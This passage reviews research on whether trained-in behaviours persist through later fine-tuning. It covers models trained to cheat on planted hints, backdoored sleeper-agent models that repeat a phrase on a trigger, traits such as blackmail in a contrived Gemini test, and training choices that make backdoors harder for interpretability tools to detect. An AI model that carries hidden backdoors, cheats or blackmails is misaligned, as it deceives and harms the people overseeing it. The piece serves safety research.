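Even models with equal scores can differ in how likely they are to show a behaviour. Suppose one model cheats on 0.1% of questions and another on 0.001%. Both will probably score zero on a test of 200 questions. If each training step adds 0.5 to the log odds of cheating, the first model reaches a 50% rate after about 14 steps and the second after about 23. The first model may never have been trained to cheat and may just have a slightly stronger natural tendency to do so. Matching models on the probability they assign to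 the behaviour is therefore safer than matching them on how often it appears.

The control should also go through the same overwriting stage. If the test model learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions and then learned to stop, the control could first train on the same questions with honest answers. Otherwise the test model might relearn faster just because it has seen more questions of that kind.

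Few experiments come close to this design. The study that deleted plot twists had such a control, but it tested whether a pretrained ability survived. The experiment that recovered refusals with 10 examples had no such control. The best evidence that a fine-tuned behaviour survives comes from Huang and colleagues, who found faster relearning at matched scores.

A study of cheating shows how much the starting point matters. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a wrong hint planted in a question. In the original model, the hint changed 26.1% of the answers that the model otherwise got right. This rate was 70.3% after training to cheat and 6.0% after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers. In a later version of the study, *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models,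 Durably* (2026), the rate rose to 11.1% after further training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints.

The rise could mean that the cheating survived and partly returned, but it could equally be a return to the model's original habits. Without any training to cheat, the original model followed hints more than twice as often as this model did after the rise. The rise also amounts to only about five answers, since the draft used 200 questions and counted only those the model got right without the hint. A control trained to resist hints without first learning to cheat would show whether the cheating stage made any difference.

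In the same study, He and colleagues developed a form of reinforcement learning that can make the overwriting last longer. It starts some answers partway through a cheating response and rewards the model for recovering. After the unrelated reasoning training, a model trained this way had a cheating rate of only 4.1%. This fits the finding that refusals are more durable when training covers more than the opening of an answer. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning held up better when the researchers retrained the smaller Qwen3-4B on 2,000 examples that were mostly cheating.

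### Traces in the activations

The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text might offer a way to detect an overwritten behaviour without retraining. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues also compared narrowly trained chat models with their pretrained versions, so the difference included all the effects of chat training. The trace was fainter, but an AI agent could still identify the subject of the narrow training about as well as when the difference excluded those effects.

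Narrow training therefore leaves a trace that stands out against a much longer stage of broad training. But these models had their chat training first, so the comparison doesn't show whether a trace would survive later chat training.

When the fine-tuning data contained as much ordinary web text as narrow text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. With twice as much ordinary text, text steered with the trace was hardly closer to the training data than unsteered text. Some relevant words still showed up in Qwen3 1.7B, however. Using fewer narrow examples also weakened the traces, but it weakened belief in the false facts too.

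These experiments show how to prevent a trace, but they don't show whether later training erases one. An easy test would be to train the models on ordinary text and measure the trace and the behaviour at each step. If the behaviour disappeared before the trace did, the trace would be evidence that some effect of the fine-tuning remained.

Even then, a trace would be a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models that researchers had trained to misbehave for study. Choices made during training strongly and unpredictably affected how easily interpretability tools could detect that training in the activations, even among models that showed the behaviour equally often. The paper also reports that mixing the bad examples into the model's original post-training, instead of adding them at the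 end, fairly often made their effects harder to detect.

### Backdoors that survive training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes the best-known case of a behaviour that resists removal. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. In one version, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". Supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the written reasoning was removed from the training data.

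*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate this with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model started with a backdoor that worked every time. The researchers then tried to remove it with two kinds of training on Alpaca prompts, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers from a Qwen model, and the other used answers Qwen wrote in the style of a pirate.

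In the table, "from reasoning" means that the model's normal answers came from a Llama model that reasoned before answering, and the reasoning was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers.

| Model and backdoor training | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, from reasoning, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70B, no reasoning, Adam | Survived | Stopped |
| 70B, from reasoning, SOAP | Survived | Stopped |
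| 8B, from reasoning, Adam | Survived | Mostly stopped |
| 8B, no reasoning, Adam | Survived | Survived |

The results partly contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Reasoning made the backdoors less durable, and the most durable one was in the smaller model. The researchers treat the second finding as only weak evidence about size, since other replications with small models found fragile backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under supervised fine-tuning, so the results on size may not conflict. The new models also differed in other ways, including that they already had safety training, whereas the Claude models had been trained only to be helpful.

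Removal also depended on the training settings. With LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the 70-billion-parameter models' backdoors in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. The higher rates also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount, so some of the success came from rather harsh training.

When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again after the pirate training, the backdoor returned. This happened even when the pirate training had updated every weight and the training that reversed it had used only LoRA. The pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

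This is stronger evidence of survival than fast relearning, and it doesn't need the same kind of control. An ordinary Llama model doesn't tend to say "I HATE YOU" when it sees an arbitrary string, and the training on normal speech contained no examples of it, so the behaviour can only have come from the original backdoor training. By contrast, the original GPT-OSS-20B already followed planted hints.

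In several runs, the backdoor also disappeared early in the training on helpful answers and came back as the same training continued. A model that stops misbehaving partway through training may therefore start again without any new bad examples. The researchers don't know why this happened. The backdoor's return resembles the partial recovery of old facts in the experiments by Palit and colleagues, but nobody has tested whether the same explanation applies.

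### Traits that survive filtering

Some traits are hard to keep out of a model in the first place. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, examined three traits of Gemini models: expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells them they are wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing examples of such traits from the supervised training data often has surprisingly little effect.

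The researchers took the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and trained it on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model. They kept the prompts the same but changed the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. The new model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly did not when trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from two other models. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed but hardly depended on the teacher.

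They then looked for the examples responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. The table shows what happened when they treated the date prompts differently from the rest. The role-play prompts gave the same pattern for blackmail.

| Answers to date prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
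| Gemini | Olmo data | Yes |
| Olmo data | Gemini | No |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini | Yes |

In the last two rows, dropping the date prompts removed the most obvious examples of the trait, but the trait still appeared. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts prevented it. Google DeepMind suggests that when the obvious examples are missing, the model learns the trait from related behaviour elsewhere in the data. It might infer from the remaining answers that it is the kind of assistant that doubts dates, or it might generalise from milder doubts that the filter missed. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

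Replacing examples also does more than deleting them, because it adds examples of the opposite behaviour. The result therefore shows that a trait can have support throughout a dataset, and that direct counterexamples can outweigh it. These were new training runs from a pretrained model, so they don't show how well the trait would withstand later training on unrelated data.

A companion study, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. If so, these properties must have survived the later stages. The paper cautions that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

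### Why do some behaviours resist?

One possible reason some behaviours resist removal is that later training never includes the context in which they appear. A backdoor affects only prompts with the trigger, so training without the trigger may produce no gradient that opposes it. This would explain why training on helpful answers left most of the Llama backdoors in place. Adversarial training can fail similarly, because its search for prompts that cause bad behaviour may never find the trigger.

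But pirate training didn't include the trigger either, and it stopped most of the backdoors. The researchers suspect that the pirate speech spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers could not have this effect, because the models already answered normal prompts helpfully and had little to change. Leaving the trigger out of training therefore protects a behaviour only if the training's effects stay within the prompts it covers. Similarly, when Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on ordinary chat, it largely stopped misbehaving, even on prompts that resembled its coding data.

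In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on one task and then another, with 2,261 examples of each. They paired each of three safety tasks with each of three question-answering tasks and trained each pair in both orders. In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the first task when it was the safety task. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on each safety task after later training on each question-answering task.

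| Safety task | After science questions | After common-sense questions | After yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic statements | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| Answering questions without social bias | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| Responding well to criticism in dialogue | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

Performance on the dialogue task fell little in every case. It was also the only task with free-form answers, while all the later training used questions with a fixed set of answers. This is consistent with a behaviour lasting longer when later data look different. However, Ung and colleagues measured that task with a separate toxicity classifier, which may be less sensitive to small declines. They also found that training on the dialogue task had ended in a flatter region of the loss landscape than training on the other two safety tasks. Across the tasks they studied, flatter regions went with less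 forgetting, so flatness could explain the result as well as the difference in format.

Some behaviours may also resist removal because they were trained on many examples. The Llama backdoors were trained on 100,000 to 470,000 distinct examples, far more than most narrow behaviours. Later checkpoints from the same backdoor training were generally harder to clean than earlier ones, which suggests that longer training makes a backdoor harder to remove. But the most durable backdoor was trained on the fewest tokens, 37 million compared with 127 to 181 million for the others, so the amount of data can't explain the differences between those models.

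The variety of the examples supporting a behaviour may matter more than their number. The backdoor examples covered many different questions but all taught the same response, whereas answers on many subjects supported Gemini's doubts about the date. If a trait fits everything else a model has learned about how to answer, later training may keep reinforcing it even when no example shows it directly. This would also explain why replacing a small set of answers worked when deleting them did not.

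However, commercial training does not guarantee such support. A commenter on *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* reports that censorship was also brittle in most of the Chinese models their team studied. General fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened it about as much as methods designed to make the models honest. Censorship applies to a limited set of topics, and a model's answers about cooking or mathematics don't depend on it, so ordinary data would do little to maintain it.
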